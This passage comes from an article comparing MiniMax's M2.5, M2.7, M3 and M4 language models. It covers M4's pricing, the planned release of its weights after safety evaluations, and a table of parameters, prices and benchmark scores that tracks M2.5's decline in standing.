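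Developers outside China pay US$0.80 per million input tokens and US$3.10 per million output tokens for M4, with cached input at US$0.05. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) lists the Chinese prices as 5 yuan and 20 yuan. Uncached input and output each cost more than two and a half times as much as they did for M2.5.

MiniMax had not yet released M4's weights when some coverage called it the best open-source model. Artificial Analysis classed M4 as proprietary in early December. MiniMax plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). That is a change from M2.5, for which it published no safety tests.

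MiniMax is already developing M4.1. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, promised that the gap with Opus 5.5 would continue to shrink, but not that M4.1 would beat it. 快科技 expects M4.1 before the next Lunar New Year, which would repeat M2.5's timing.

### M2.5's level in December 2026

No benchmark in the table covers all four flagship models. MiniMax reported the SWE-bench Pro scores, which cover only the first three, and Artificial Analysis replaced its index between M2.7 and M4. The prices assume 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. M4's price is calculated from its price list.

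| | M2.5 | M2.7 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | 11–13 February | 18 March | 1 June | 3 December |
| Total parameters | 230 billion | 230 billion | 428 billion | 2.74 trillion |
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 23 billion | 66 billion |
| Context window, tokens | About 200,000 | About 200,000 | Up to 1 million | 1 million |
| Average price per million tokens | US$0.21 | US$0.22 | US$0.22 | US$0.51 |
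| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 56.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Intelligence Index, early 2026 | 42 | 50 | – | – |
| Intelligence Index, late 2026 | – | – | 19 | 47 |

The two index rows use different tests, so M4's 47 does not mean it did worse than M2.7, which scored 50. Artificial Analysis gives no current score for MiniMax M2.5, which it marks as deprecated and now tests less often. M3 did slightly better than M2.5 on both SWE-bench tests, so M2.5 would probably score no more than about 19 on the current index. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model designed to use few active parameters, scored 20 in November.

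By that estimate, M2.5 fell from a three-way tie for third among open-weight models in February to the level of a small model about nine months later. It is also no longer a bargain, since M3.1 Flash scores 29 and costs about half as much per token.

M2.5 still has some practical advantages for people who run models themselves. Its weights need about 220 gigabytes of memory, while M4's would need about 2.6 terabytes at the same numerical precision. A company that has the hardware to run M2.5 and has already tested it on its own bug repairs may have little reason to replace it for that work.
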